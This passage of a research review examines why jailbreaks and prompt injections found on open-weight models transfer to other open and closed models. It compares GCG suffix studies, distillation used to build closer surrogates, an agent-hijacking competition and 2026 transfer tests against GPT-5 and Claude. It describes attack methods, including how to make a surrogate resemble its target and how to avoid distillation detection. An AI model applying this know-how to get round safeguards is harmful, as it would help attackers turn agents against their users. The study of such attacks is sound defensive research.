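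Too much freedom can't be the whole explanation, though. Even the 32-by-32 photographs in the classifier test have about 10^7,400 possible values, far more than a suffix, and attacks on those did transfer. However, the researchers limited how far each pixel could move, which reduces this number, and forcing one wrong label is easier than forcing a long harmful answer. If the problem is too much freedom, a better-constrained search should make images transfer, whereas if it is mismatched connectors, an attacker needs a surrogate that closely resembles the target. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported some transfer with a constrained image, which succeeded on 32.26% of a milder set of harmful requests, averaged over three small closed models, compared with 20.00% without an attack.

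### Shared features, imitation and the reading of intent

Gupta and colleagues' proof doesn't explain why separately trained models would have similar weaknesses. The best-known answer comes from research on image classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that different models tend to learn similar non-robust features. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps a model give the right answer on ordinary data but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. If two classifiers recognise cats partly by a faint texture that people don't notice, an attacker who alters the texture fools both. This fits the early finding that networks trained on separate sets of images mislabel some of the same altered images, often with the same wrong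 label. Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of web text, so they could share weaknesses in the same way.

Shared features can't explain why attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other, since any similarity between two models is mutual. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on a Llama 3.2 model worked much better on a Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. They describe Llama as better aligned, so a suffix strong enough to overcome its refusals may be more than strong enough for Qwen. They also linked a suffix's success to how far it pushes the model's internal state away from refusing, which only someone with the weights can measure.

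Imitation is a narrower explanation, which Zou and colleagues suspected in the case of Vicuna and ChatGPT. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, a model trained on another's outputs learns something close to f but develops different internal representations. Input attacks should therefore transfer from the copy to the original, while representation attacks shouldn't. Papernot and colleagues relied on this transfer of input attacks when they used local substitutes to attack commercial image classifiers. Models fine-tuned from the same weights also share internal representations, so both kinds of attack should transfer between them.

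Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, instead examine how the target model interprets the request. They followed a harmful request with an unfinished sentence about the user's intent, removed the words one at a time, and measured how much each removal changed the model's prediction of the next word. They used these changes to calculate each part of the input's share of the model's focus. In a version of Llama 2 without safety training, every word had a similar share. After safety training, the two words that revealed the harmful purpose had a combined share of 58%.

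Lin and colleagues then added a suffix found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. On that model, the suffix received 63% of the focus, and the share of the two revealing words fell to 15%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the suffix received only 35%, the two words received 26%, and the model refused. The researchers conclude that the suffix works by distracting the model, and that the distraction depends on details of the model the suffix was developed on. Swapping the suffix's two halves cut its share on the 7-billion model to 40%. These figures come from a single example request. The method also shows only that focus and refusal changed together, so the suffix's smaller share may have resulted from the attack's failure rather than caused it.

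The transfer tests by Lin and colleagues are a problem for any theory based only on similarity. Suffixes developed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat worked on 1.4% of 520 requests to the 13-billion-parameter version, but on 92.3% for Vicuna and 96.1% for a model from the French company Mistral. Lin and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and they report no control without the attack. Both choices can only inflate the rates, so Vicuna and the Mistral model might have answered without the suffixes, but the larger Llama model's rate was low despite this. That low rate might partly reflect weak suffixes, as the searches used an average of 495 of the 500 steps allowed.

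### What the explanations predict about closed systems

Each explanation leads to different expectations about closed systems, and outsiders can check only some of them.

| Explanation | Expectation for closed systems | What outsiders can test | What needs inside access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input and representation attacks | Text can transfer; images mostly fail unless the surrogate is a close relative | Whether text and images made on open models work | How the target processes images, and how its inner numbers line up with the surrogate's |
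| Shared features | All developers' models are exposed, and varied surrogates work best | Whether attacks made on varied surrogates do better | What data the target learned from, and which features it learned |
| Imitation | Systems that have public copies are the most exposed | Whether attacks improve after someone trains a copy on the target's answers | Whether the target itself learned from another system's answers |
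| Reading of intent | The firmness of the target's refusals matters more than its likeness to the surrogate | Whether success rates differ between targets, with unattacked controls | Which words led to a refusal, and whether the model or a filter refused |

Outsiders can't easily separate these explanations using the 2023 results. Suffixes developed on Vicuna worked on PaLM-2, which fits the shared-features explanation. The result would also fit imitation if Google's training data included ChatGPT's answers, and Google hasn't published enough detail about the data to rule this out. Claude 2's near-immunity fits imitation, but it fits the intent account equally well, because Claude 2 may have refused more firmly.

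The theory of input and representation attacks is especially hard to refute on closed systems, because nobody outside the company can check whether the closed model's representations are aligned with the open model's. If an image made on an open model fails on a closed one, that fits the theory. If it works, a supporter can say the representations must have been aligned. Gupta and colleagues also tested only models with a separate connector, while most large commercial models learn images and text together from the start. They mention that Javier Rando and colleagues failed in 2024 to transfer image jailbreaks between these integrated models, and suggest that such models also represent images differently from one another, but they didn't test this.

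Some researchers argue that the representations of different models become more alike as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues point out that, if this is right, representation attacks and image jailbreaks might begin to transfer between unrelated models. An attacker would still need an interface that accepts the attack, and closed systems accept images but not soft prompts.

The practical risk is clearest for companies that fine-tune an open-weight model and sell access to the result. The product looks closed to customers, but anyone who works out which model it came from can download a closely related one. The two models would share features and internal arrangement, so both image and text jailbreaks could transfer. The company's filters might still block the attack, and a customer who sees a refusal usually can't tell whether it came from the filter or the model.

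## Controlled experiments between open models

Researchers have much more control over an experiment when both the surrogate and the target are open-weight models. They can check that the attack worked on the surrogate, compare how the two models represent the same text, or train one base model in several ways and see which version is hardest to break.

### Thirteen targets

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how widely the 2023 result holds. They repeated the GCG searches of Zou and colleagues with the same three sets of surrogates: the smaller Vicuna, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They ran three searches for each set and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They scored each suffix by how much it raised the percentage of requests that a model answered harmfully, so a rise from 8% to 20% would score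 12 points. A separate safety classifier judged the answers.

Transfer was patchy. Suffixes from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only sets had some effect on the smaller Guanaco. The average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. The tests used the same 25 requests as the searches, which should have made success easier.

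The models that resisted best were Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety training. The other models had at most learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning. But suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference optimisation for safety.

The preference-optimised models were also hard to attack directly. Meade and colleagues ran three searches of up to 24 hours each on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and two of the resulting suffixes never worked on that model. The average gain across the three was 4 percentage points, so the third suffix must have worked on about three of the 25 requests. Suffixes didn't transfer between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat in either direction. Failures like these are weak evidence about transfer, because a suffix that doesn't work on the model it was developed on has little effect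 to transfer.

Comparing 13 models from different developers can't show that preference optimisation made the difference, since the models also differ in their data and starting weights. Meade and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three models from the base version of Llama 2, the same starting point as Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained one on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, one on a general set of instructions with a few hundred safety examples added, and one on answers that a base model had written under human guidelines. All three looked safe on plain harmful requests, giving harmful answers 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of the time on average across five test sets, compared with 0.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But GCG reached high success rates on all three within the first few steps of the search, while Llama-2-7B-Chat was much slower and harder to break.

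The model that imitated Llama-2-7B-Chat picked up its refusals but not its resistance to attack. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimisation, because Meta presumably gave its own model far more safety training of every kind. But it does show that a low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is weak evidence that a model will resist a search-based attack.

Meade and colleagues also tried their suffixes on OpenAI's models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4, but drew few conclusions from either result. OpenAI might have patched its models against such suffixes, and nobody outside the company knew which filters and hidden instructions it used with the models.

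### What strength and similarity predict

Angell and colleagues tested whether an attacker could predict transfer from how well an attack works on the surrogate and how similar the surrogate is to the target. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Most of the attacks were published jailbreaks that had not been developed on these models. The researchers applied 33 kinds, including role play and translation into rare languages, to 313 harmful requests. They sent the resulting 10,329 inputs to every model ten times, which produced about two million answers.

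Using ten answers per input mattered because, for nearly one input in five, the judge gave at least one answer the lowest possible score and at least one the highest. An input's strength on the surrogate was its average score, and an input succeeded on the target if its best answer scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activations at the last token, about four fifths of the way through its layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models count as similar if each prompt has mostly the same neighbours in both.

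Suppose the researchers looked at only three neighbours. If one model's nearest neighbours of a prompt are a, b and c, and the other's are b, c and d, the lists share two (b and c) of the four prompts that appear on either list, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. With lists of 100, an overlap of 0.5 means the models share about 67 neighbours per prompt, while two unrelated models would share about one by chance. Angell and colleagues rarely saw an overlap above 0.5.

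The measure depends only on which prompts are near each other in a model's internal representations, so rotating those representations wouldn't change it. That makes it a sensible measure for text jailbreaks, which are input attacks. Gupta and colleagues prove that such a rotation stops representation attacks from transferring but has no effect on input attacks.

The researchers summarised each pair of models with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the surrogate than a randomly chosen input that failed, with ties counting as half. Suppose four inputs have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the surrogate, and those with 0.9 and 0.3 succeed on the target. The success has the higher strength in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5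 on average, and perfect prediction would give 1.

An attack's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC. Dissimilar pairs varied, and some had AUROCs as high as those of similar pairs. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 were that large, and three of those were closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

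An AUROC measures how well inputs are ranked, so a high value helps an attacker choose which inputs to try first but not predict how many will work. It could be close to 1 even for a target on which only 1% of inputs succeed. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of each pair, so the 380 ordered pairs provide only 190 separate values.

### Which way attacks transfer, and how size matters

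Averaging the two directions hides any difference between them, which can be large. For example, Ball and colleagues reported in October 2025 that suffixes from the better-aligned Llama model (1 billion parameters) succeeded much more often on Qwen (3 billion) than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on both models. Successes from Qwen to Llama were so rare that a statistical analysis found no property of the suffixes or requests that predicted them.

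The asymmetry complicates the link between strength and transfer. In a related test on the Llama model, ordinary GCG suffixes worked in 552 of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request, or 1.4%. By Angell and colleagues' measure, most of these suffixes would be weak. Yet suffixes from the same kind of search on this model were the ones that transferred better. Strength on the surrogate may therefore be a good way to rank attacks made on the same model but not to compare attacks made on different models.

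Ball and colleagues compared only one pair of models in both directions, so some difference other than alignment might explain the result. But the result fits the earlier finding by Lin and colleagues that suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on Vicuna far more often than on the larger Llama-2-Chat. Researchers have seen the same asymmetry among commercial models.

For an attacker, this creates a trade-off. A firmly trained surrogate may yield suffixes that transfer better, but Meade and colleagues' searches on such models often found nothing. Size may make the search harder still. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models, with these success rates:

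| Model | Parameters | Harmful requests, by refusal phrases | Harmful requests, by GPT-4o as judge | Coding requests, by GPT-4o as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | not used | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The researchers, who work at the company Hydrox AI, suggest that larger models are harder to attack because the loss changes in more complicated ways as the suffix changes, so the search gets stuck more easily. They couldn't use the phrase check on GPT-OSS because the model writes out its reasoning, which rarely includes a stock refusal. Requests to write harmful code succeeded more often than other harmful requests on all three models.

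The three models come from three developers, so the experiment can't separate size from training. In Ball and colleagues' pair, the Llama model was harder to break than a Qwen model three times its size, the opposite of the trend. Tan and colleagues also kept their searches short to save computing power, and longer ones might have done better on GPT-OSS. Their figures are for direct attacks and don't show whether a suffix found on a small model would work on a large one. If the trend is real, the largest open models are harder to use as surrogates for GCG, because an attacker has to break the surrogate before transferring the attack.

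### Making a surrogate more like its target

Similarity and transfer could be correlated only because similar models often come from the same developer and have had similar safety training. Angell and colleagues tested this by making models more similar and checking whether attacks then transferred better.

The experiments used three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, the surrogate was trained to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The target never received a harmful request. The training data also included some of the surrogate's own refusals, to keep it from losing its safeguards.

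The overlap between the models rose in all three pairs, mostly early in training. The largest rise, from 0.28 to 0.42, was for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The two models went from sharing about 44 in 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family, such as from a larger Llama 3 model to a smaller one, barely changed the overlap. Angell and colleagues suggest that such models are already about as similar as their capacity allows, because they often share training data or come from the same parent.

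They then measured transfer in two ways. In one test, they selected the published jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate and measured their average strength on the target. This average rose in all three pairs as the surrogate learned, especially when the researchers kept only the strongest jailbreaks. The target and the pool of jailbreaks stayed the same, so only the selection changed. Distillation had made a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate a better predictor of its strength on the target.

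In the other test, the researchers generated new attacks by running a version of GCG on each surrogate before and after distillation. The suffixes from the distilled version always transferred better, and much better for the larger models. This is close to the test that Zou and colleagues called for after the 2023 experiment, but with open models in place of ChatGPT and Claude.

The experiments covered three pairs and one training recipe, which is a small sample. For the new attacks, the researchers compared the original surrogate with the best checkpoint from each distillation run, which would overstate the benefit of distillation if they chose that checkpoint by how well its attacks transferred. Some of the gain might also come from the extra training itself, regardless of what the surrogate learned. A comparison with a surrogate trained on a third model's answers would have helped test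 this.

Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat suggests a limit to the method. The copy refused like the original but was much easier to break, and they found almost no transfer to the original from any of the 21 surrogates or sets of surrogates they tried. If surrogates that are harder to break give stronger suffixes, as Ball and colleagues' pair suggests, then a cheap copy is close to its target but too easy to break, and some of its suffixes will be too weak for the original.

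A company that keeps its weights private still can't stop others from using its model's answers to harmless questions to build a closer surrogate. It has to answer such questions because that is the service it sells. The questions wouldn't trigger a safety filter, and 52,000 answers is a modest number for a business customer.

### From open targets to closed products

Angell and colleagues conclude that safeguards trained into a model's weights will remain vulnerable to attacks of this kind, and that developers need separate classifiers outside the model. Their experiment included no such classifiers. None of these studies of open models included the filters, hidden instructions and account monitoring that can surround a commercial model. The transfer rates therefore measure how often attacks work once they reach the model, and can't show how often they would reach it.

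Open models may also resemble one another more than they resemble closed ones. In Angell and colleagues' main analysis, 57 of the 190 pairs consist of models from the same family. Seven of the 13 models Meade and colleagues used are Meta's or descend from Meta's. An attacker who picks an open surrogate for a closed target will usually be pairing models from different developers, and their overlap is probably low. Angell and colleagues' results are least helpful for such pairs, since some dissimilar pairs had high AUROCs and others didn't. The attacker can't measure the overlap either, because this requires access to the target's internals.

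However, developers' training data overlap heavily, and some open models may have learned directly from closed ones. If so, open and closed models are more alike than their separate origins suggest.

### Reports that open-weight developers copied closed models

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had made headlines, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a letter to a US House committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

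In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, which makes Qwen, of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. Anthropic said that the operators had made Claude write out its reasoning, and that Alibaba had used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At that point, Anthropic was accusing at least seven Chinese developers.

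In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI similarly accuse six developers of distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. All six have released open-weight models. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used Claude's Fable model to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

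These are accusations from competitors and from a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. Chen and Zhang (2026) give the Chinese response in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the state-run *Global Times*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic's September list of accused companies included SenseTime. The practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

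Anthropic has warned that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Angell and colleagues' result suggests that a distilled model with public weights would also give attackers a ready-made surrogate for the closed model it learned from. The exchanges attributed to Alibaba would amount to about 2,900 times as many answers as each of Angell and colleagues' surrogates learned from.

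More answers may not make a surrogate proportionally better, since the overlap in the experiment levelled off before the surrogate had seen all 52,000 answers. A commercial developer also trains on much other material, which could dilute whatever the model picks up from Claude. Researchers could test the claim without account records by developing attacks on Qwen versions from before and after the alleged distillation and comparing how often they work on Claude, with unattacked requests as a control. A difference would be hard to interpret if the newer versions were also harder to attack directly, but a large rise in transfer to Claude and not to other closed models would be good evidence of copying.

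A small surrogate project would be harder for developers to spot than large-scale distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of distillation that the agencies describe, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that hit their limits at once and groups of accounts that act together. Someone who spread 52,000 ordinary questions over a few weeks would show few of these signs. The agencies also suggest that providers vary their answers or route suspected distillers to weaker models. These measures might also make a surrogate less faithful, but they only work on customers the provider already suspects.

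## Tests of transfer against closed systems since 2025

Researchers have also tested attacks developed on open-weight models against recent closed ones, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Four studies from 2026 report very different success rates. In two, which tested prompt injections, attacks that had beaten a Qwen model almost never worked on Claude. In the other two, which tested jailbreaks, the attacks worked on Claude 15% to 24% of the time, and in one of the two, they also worked on GPT-5 70% of the time. But the studies also differ in how they chose their attacks and judged the results.

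### Injections against agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read a calendar, send an email or pay a bill, so a prompt injection can make it take harmful actions. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested automated prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a test suite that simulates office software, a bank, a travel agency and the chat program Slack. In each setting they paired each of five ordinary user tasks with each of four malicious goals, for 80 pairs in total.

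An attack counted as a success only if the agent did exactly what the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular email. A program checked this by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards, so the final success rates, unlike most jailbreak results, don't depend on a judge model.

For the transfer test, the researchers used GCG to search for strings of meaningless text that surround a plain statement of the attacker's goal. The surrogate was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. They made some injections for a single task and others to work across many tasks. From the 80 pairs, they then picked 20 where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B and ran those injections unchanged on seven other models. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

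| Target | Injection made for one task | Injection made for many tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The injections kept much of their effect on a Qwen model nearly 60 times the size of the surrogate, but lost almost all of it on models from other companies. Size alone therefore can't explain why they failed on GPT-5. Some of the injections that succeeded on the larger Qwen models might have worked without the optimised strings. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time on the Slack tasks and 20% on the banking tasks.

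The injections made for many tasks did worse on the surrogate than the single-task injections, but better on the larger Qwen models and on Gemini. The single-task injections may have overfitted to the surrogate, as the longest searches did in 2023.

These results come from strings optimised on one small surrogate, so they are weaker evidence about optimised strings in general. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that using several surrogates, as Zou and colleagues did, might have raised their success rates. They also cite another automated method, by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), that had high success rates on several leading models in the same test suite.

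A further experiment raises doubts about how much the gradients helped. The researchers replaced GCG's gradient-based choice of tokens with a random one and left the rest of the search unchanged. On the Slack and office tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for the original. The random version still has to measure how likely the model is to begin its reply in the desired way, so an attacker who can see only the model's answers couldn't use it. But if gradients add little, open weights are less useful to this kind of attacker than they would otherwise be.

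### Searching on GPT-5 directly

Hofer and colleagues compared transfer attacks with one that needs no surrogate model. In that attack, one language model writes an injection, a second scores the agent's reaction, and the first revises the injection. This search needs only the agent's visible behaviour, so an attacker can run it on a closed model.

On Qwen3-4B, the direct search succeeded about 45% of the time, compared with about 24% for GCG, although GCG had full access to the weights. On GPT-5, the direct search, which requires only an ordinary account, succeeded 4.5% of the time with injections made for one task and 4.7% with injections made for many. Strings transferred from small open models succeeded less than 1% of the time across the full set of 80 pairs.

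The direct search looks more dangerous when repeated tries count. The researchers report that on GPT-5, at least one of four independent attempts succeeded on 30.0% of task pairs for injections made for many tasks, and on about 14% for injections made for one. The 30.0% must include more than four single runs, because four runs that each succeed 4.7% of the time on average can cover at most 18.8% of the pairs (4 × 4.7%). The researchers ran every finished injection six times, so the figure probably counts a success in any of 24 runs.

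The comparison between direct search and transfer changes two things at once, because the direct search produced readable text and GCG produced gibberish. A cleaner test would replay the readable injections found on Qwen3-4B against GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues give no rates for that, but most of the injections would probably fail, given the difference they describe between the two models. Injections that claimed authority over the agent often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them and carried on with the user's task, or asked the user for more details. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like a normal part of the document and seemed to help with what the user wanted.

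This suggests a reason why attacks developed on weak models fail on strong ones. Crude injections already work on Qwen3-4B, so an attacker searching on that model can stop before finding the subtler ones.

The direct search also had limits. For many of the travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of the search, the injections never worked on GPT-5. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the model writing the injections, the success rate on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. An attacker who searches directly therefore needs access to a capable model to write the injections, and the target's developer can see the attacker's queries.

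### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks collected from people in a three-week competition run by Gray Swan AI. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, four of them open-weight.

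Each of the 41 scenarios began with an agent in the middle of a task, and the participant could write part of an email, file or web page that the agent was about to read. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. The website hid the models' identities. Participants sent messages through the same interface whether or not a model's weights were public, so the competition measures how well attacks that succeed against an open model transfer, not how much access to the weights helps an attacker.

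Of all attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each one once on every model. The table shows how often attacks that had succeeded on one model worked on others.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number | On Claude Opus 4.5 | On other models |
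| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 VL (open-weight) | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | (source) | 44–81% |

A rounded 0% of 276 means that at most one attack on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks on Qwen3 VL were not harmless to every closed model, because the more vulnerable group includes closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The 95 attacks that the organisers published had all beaten Qwen but failed on every closed model.)

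About 67 of the 2,679 attacks in the whole set (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. The set includes 44 attacks that had already worked on Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked again. So at most about 45 of the successes came from attacks that had worked on other models, a rate of roughly 1.7%.

The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 transferred best by far. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome firm safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. The same asymmetry appears between open models, but in the competition it appeared between leading commercial ones.

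The high rates of 44% to 81% may have other causes. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition. If those were the easiest scenarios, attacks on them would also tend to work on other models, and the organisers didn't limit the comparison to scenarios that the models had in common. Participants could also reuse ideas across models, so an attack that beat Opus 4.5 may have started as an attack on another model. About 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity, which makes it more likely that this reuse affected the rates.

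The competition may also understate how well the models resist attack in practice. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which a real attacker often wouldn't. The organisers turned off reasoning in most of the models to compare them with models that lack it. When they ran the attacks on Kimi K2 in both modes, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without.

Anthropic proposed the competition in which its model ranked first, and some of the co-authors work there. But other co-authors work at OpenAI and Meta, and participants couldn't see which model was Claude. Two studies without Anthropic co-authors also found that Claude resists transferred attacks.

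The results suggest that developing attacks on a model like Qwen3 VL is a poor way to beat Opus 4.5. The attacks that worked on the most models came from people who had beaten a closed model directly. This could change if somebody released the weights of a model as hard to break as Opus 4.5. Attackers could then search it privately for as long as they liked, and the attacks they found would probably work on many other models. Hofer and colleagues also leave open whether the gap they measured will persist as open models approach the capabilities of closed ones.

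### Two studies of jailbreaks

The highest transfer rates come from *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026). It used gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the surrogate for developing readable jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (a detailed guide that a novice could follow). The researchers sent 40 attacks that had scored 5 on the surrogate, unchanged, to five closed models. They counted a score of at least 4 (a nearly complete set of instructions) as a success.

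| Target | Scored 0 | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 36 (90.0%) | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 28 (70.0%) | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 28 (70.0%) | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 7 (17.5%) | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 6 (15.0%) | 2 |

With only 40 attacks, the rate on GPT-5 could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%, and the difference of one attack between the two Claude models is not meaningful. But the gap between Claude and the other three models is too large to be chance. The gap also doesn't depend much on fine judgements in scoring, because the two Claude models gave 51 answers that scored 0, compared with six from the other three.

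The 70% rate is harder to trust, because the judge was gpt-oss-120B itself. The researchers chose attacks for which gpt-oss-120B had given its own answers full marks. If it overrates a certain kind of answer, such as one that sounds technical but leaves out what matters, the selection would favour attacks that produce such answers. The same judge would then repeat the error on the answers from GPT-5 and Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may have systematic biases and leave human grading for future work. The closed models gave only 200 answers, so human graders could check them all.

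The study also lacked a control on the closed models. When the researchers sent the original requests to gpt-oss-120B, none succeeded, but in a separate test that kept only the last message of each attack, 48% succeeded. The last message had apparently reworded the request, and the rewording alone accounted for much of the success. A reworded request may also ask for something milder, which GPT-5 might answer without any weakness in its safeguards. Sending the same last messages to the closed models would have helped to distinguish weak safeguards from milder requests.

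The 70% also counts only attacks that had already received the top score on the surrogate. The 28 successes on GPT-5 cover at most 56% of the study's 50 requests.

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger number of closed models and found lower but still substantial success rates. The researchers optimised 169 harmful prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and sent the resulting prompts to 45 other models. These were mostly readable text, with some tokens selected during optimisation. Averaged over two variants of each attack, the success rate was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 24.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5 (the highest of the three Claude models), 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro.

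The variant that worked better in direct attacks on open models transferred worse to all 45 targets. On Opus 4.5, it succeeded 13.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for the other variant. This again looks like overfitting to the surrogate.

Wu and colleagues do not report how often the unoptimised starting prompts worked on the closed models. On the 11 open models in their main comparison, those prompts worked 16% to 40% of the time, so the 17.5% success rate on Opus 4.5 could come mostly from transfer or mostly from the starting prompts. Some of the requests may also be less harmful than "jailbreak" suggests. The researchers' examples include a request about tax planning and one for satire about social status, and the judge model marked an answer to each as unsafe.

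The figures also contain a pattern that ordinary measurement is very unlikely to produce. The table of transfer results gives two rates for each of the 45 targets, rounded to one decimal place. The gap between the two is always an even number of tenths, such as 7.6 points for Opus 4.5 and 14.8 for GPT-5.1. If the rates were independent measurements, about half the gaps should be an odd number of tenths. In the comparison of direct attacks on 11 open models, the two variants differ by exactly 14.4 points on eight of them. The researchers may have adjusted the figures before publishing them. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the figures are weak evidence about any particular closed model.

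### Why the rates differ so much

The results conflict most clearly for Opus 4.5. In the competition, attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL almost never worked on it, but in the study by Wu and colleagues, attacks optimised on Qwen2.5-14B worked on it 17.5% of the time.

The conflicting results on Opus 4.5 can't be explained by readable text transferring better than optimised strings. People wrote the competition's attacks, mostly in readable language, yet the ones that beat Qwen3 VL failed on Opus 4.5. The prompts that did work on Opus 4.5 included machine-chosen tokens. The explanation does fit the low rates that Hofer and colleagues found for GCG.

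The difference between injections and jailbreaks probably explains more. A jailbreak may count as successful if it produces a harmful answer in almost any form, while an injection has to make the model act against its user, call the right tool and get every detail right. The competition usually also required the agent to hide what it had done. A model could therefore be fairly easy to jailbreak and still be very hard to hijack with an injection. Testing this would require developing both kinds of attack on the same surrogate and sending them to the same closed models.

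Replaying only the attacks that worked on the source model raises the measured transfer rate, but it doesn't explain why the four studies' rates differ. Three of the studies did this, and two of those three found the lowest rates. Wu and colleagues tested all of their attacks, even those that had failed on the source model, and still found more transfer than either injection study.

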